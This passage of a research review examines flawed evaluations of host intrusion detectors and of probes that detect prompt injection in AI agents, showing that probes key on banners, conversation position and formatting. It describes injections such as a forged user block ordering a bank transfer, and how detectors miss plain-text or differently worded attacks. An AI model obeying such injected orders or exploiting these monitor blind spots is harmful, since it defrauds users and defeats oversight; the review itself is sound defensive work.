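Poor data explain some of the low scores. Cadets has only 130 different command strings for nearly 225,000 processes, and FiveDirections records a command for just 3.1% of processes. A complex model has little to learn from such records. Theia has the most complete and varied records, and it was the only recording on which Theseus clearly beat the other learned detectors. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Theseus's threshold there to 60% of its original value, its F1 rose to 0.623, well above the allowlist's, and its false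 positive rate was still lower. They found this threshold by trying several on the test data, so an operator could not have known in advance to use it. Theia also differs from the other recordings in its attacks and background activity, so better records may not fully explain the result.

### Two real attacks

Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors on attacks that had happened to customers of the two security services described earlier. The first was the cryptocurrency-mining attack, which affected more than 2,000 cloud servers. They picked one of these servers at random, trained the detectors on the four days before the attack and tested them on its first day. In the second attack, an intruder was stealing information from a Windows computer and had broken in before anyone installed a detector. The four days of training data therefore included the intruder's activity. The AUROCs were:

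| Detector | Mining | Information theft |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Flash | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Orthrus | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Kairos | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| NodLink | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Without NodLink, the averages are 0.53 and 0.48, no better than guessing. NodLink did well on the mining attack because it learns from command lines, and the attackers' encoded commands were very unusual on that server. In the second attack, the intruder's activity was rare enough in the training data that NodLink still treated it as abnormal, but a busier intruder might have become part of the baseline. When Xiao and colleagues trained NodLink on clean data from another Windows machine, its AUROC fell to 0.55, so in this case training on the same machine mattered more than training on clean data.

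NodLink would still have been hard to use because it flagged 18.5% of the harmless processes in the first test and 12.7% in the second. Grouping the alarms by entity, as described earlier, would reduce the work, however.

Two attacks, each on a single machine, are too few to show how these detectors perform in general. Xiao and colleagues also kept each detector's default settings, and tuning might have improved the results. But they had first confirmed that the same code and settings reproduced the published scores. A company relying on those scores would have expected far better results than the detectors produced in these tests.

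### Banners full of gibberish

Probes for prompt injection also have near-perfect published scores. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined one such result for a computer-use agent, which operates websites by looking at screenshots. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks to a 7-billion-parameter model and added an injection to one step of each. They trained a linear probe to distinguish those steps from clean ones and tested it on 20 tasks not used in training. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the injection was a banner on the screenshot.

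They then replaced the banner's contents without changing its position, font or colour, and ran the same probe again:

| Contents of the banner | AUROC, this banner against clean steps | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

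The probe detected gibberish as well as it detected attacks and did not distinguish between them. It was somewhat better at distinguishing attacks from harmless instructions, giving the malicious banner a higher score in 18 of 20 pairs, so it may respond partly to meaning. But the test included only five harmless instructions. It was also small, and the 95% interval for the comparison with gibberish, 0.33 to 0.65, does not rule out a moderate difference.

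For injections in a page's text or a tool's output, the probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier scored 1.000 on both without using any data from the model. Its inputs were the step number, task length, prompt length and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. The last input is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so the perfect score is an artefact of the test, and a deployed monitor would not have this input. Comparing malicious with harmless inserted text is more informative. In most tasks, the probes gave the harmless text a higher score.

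### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath extended this work to six text-based agents, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each, and tried to repair the probes. In the standard evaluation, the bad cases are moments when an agent has just read an injection, and the harmless cases are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in how far along the conversation is and how much text the agent has just read.

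To find out how much these differences matter, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications used for training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. A developer could not tell from the probes' scores alone whether the probes had detected the injections or the same incidental cues.

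They then constructed matched cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injection is in the file that contains the bill. For the same moment in the same task, they compared:

- the attack, a formatted block that appears to come from the user and orders a different transfer;
- a plain-text attack, with the same order but no formatting;
- a clean twin, which is the same moment without an injection;
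- a look-alike, with the attack's formatting around a harmless notice about a meeting;
- a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe should flag only the first two. The remedy was to add clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data, so that neither position nor formatting would predict the answer. The table shows the share of each case that the probes flagged at the default threshold. The first row covers only attacks the agent carried out. All figures are medians over the six models.

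| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

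The standard probe flagged 80% of the clean twins in familiar applications, although they contained no injection. The repaired probe, which added matched cases to the data and used a different method of fitting the weights, flagged 17%. The new fitting method alone reduced the figure to 59%, and the matched cases accounted for the rest of the drop.

The cases have to be closely matched. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins to the training data reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced them only to 45%. However, a probe trained with clean twins still flagged 89% of look-alikes, so the twins did little to reduce false alarms caused by formatting.

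### What the repaired probes still miss

In new applications, the repaired probes raised few false alarms but missed more attacks, including 42% of the plain-text ones. This was partly because all their scores were lower there, which made the default threshold too strict. Setting each probe's threshold to flag 5% of clean twins gives a fairer comparison, though an operator could not do this without test labels. With thresholds set this way, the effect of matched training varied by model. It raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% on Gemma 4 31B, made no difference on gpt-oss-20b, and made the probes slightly worse on two Nemotron models.

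Matched training also removes only the shortcuts that its developers thought of. All the look-alikes in training had the same formatting. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices after other openings that attackers use, such as "TODO:", the probes with matched training wrongly flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% for the format they had seen. Probes without matched training flagged 92%.

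The benchmark may have contained other shortcuts. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application, so a probe could have learned to recognise the account number. Every run also used the same system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the agent. Nobody tried to design injections to evade the probes.

With the same matched training, a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output distinguished attacks from clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99 in both familiar and new applications. The probes scored 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.92 in new ones. But the classifier was much weaker when the attack lacked the familiar formatting. With a threshold set on the training applications, it also caught 38% of successful attacks in new applications, while the repaired probes caught 82%. The case for using probes here therefore depends on how well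 they handle unfamiliar wording and new applications, and a test on familiar attacks alone would not show that advantage.

### Controls for both fields

Anyone who tests a host detector or a probe should compare it with a trivial baseline. For the invoice agent, this could be a rule that flags any email containing an account number the company has never paid. If a probe catches no more attacks than this rule at the same false positive rate, there is little reason to use it. Even if the two score equally well, the probe may rely on a different cue from the rule. Checking this requires attacks that lack the rule's cue or harmless emails that contain it.

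Such matched cases are much easier to create for agents than for computers. A developer can run the invoice agent on the same mailbox with and without the injected sentence. When Kale and Vishwanath put injections back into clean runs, 85% to 89% of the resulting prompts were identical to those in the real attacks. But nobody can rerun a company's last working week without the intruder. The nearest equivalent for a host detector may be to have an administrator download a program, run it and contact an outside server for a legitimate reason, then check whether the detector flags this too.

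Training data also have to be separate from test data. For host detectors, this mainly means that the training data should come from an earlier period than the test data. Moon and colleagues found that Magic's released procedure broke this rule. The procedure included events from after the test period in the training data and removed links to known attack nodes before training. Dates mean little in a simulated agent benchmark, so the training and test data have to differ in tasks, attackers' goals and applications instead. Kale and Vishwanath also left out test attacks whose clean counterparts had appeared in training. Separation alone would not have exposed the position shortcut, though, because injections arrive at similar points in both halves of AgentDojo.

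Developers should fix the threshold and the method of choosing the model before they look at the test results. The choice of threshold can change which probe looks better. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged 98% of look-alikes in familiar applications. At a stricter threshold that allowed 1% of normal outputs from the training applications to be flagged, it flagged only 22%. A strict threshold therefore hides much of the shortcut without removing it, and the false alarms could return if an agent starts to receive more text that resembles an attack.

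Controls should also be designed before the results are known. Li and colleagues fixed their probe and five pass marks before training on real data, but designed the gibberish banners only after the score of 0.998 made them suspicious. They therefore call that part of the study exploratory and say that confirming it would require a new set of tasks.
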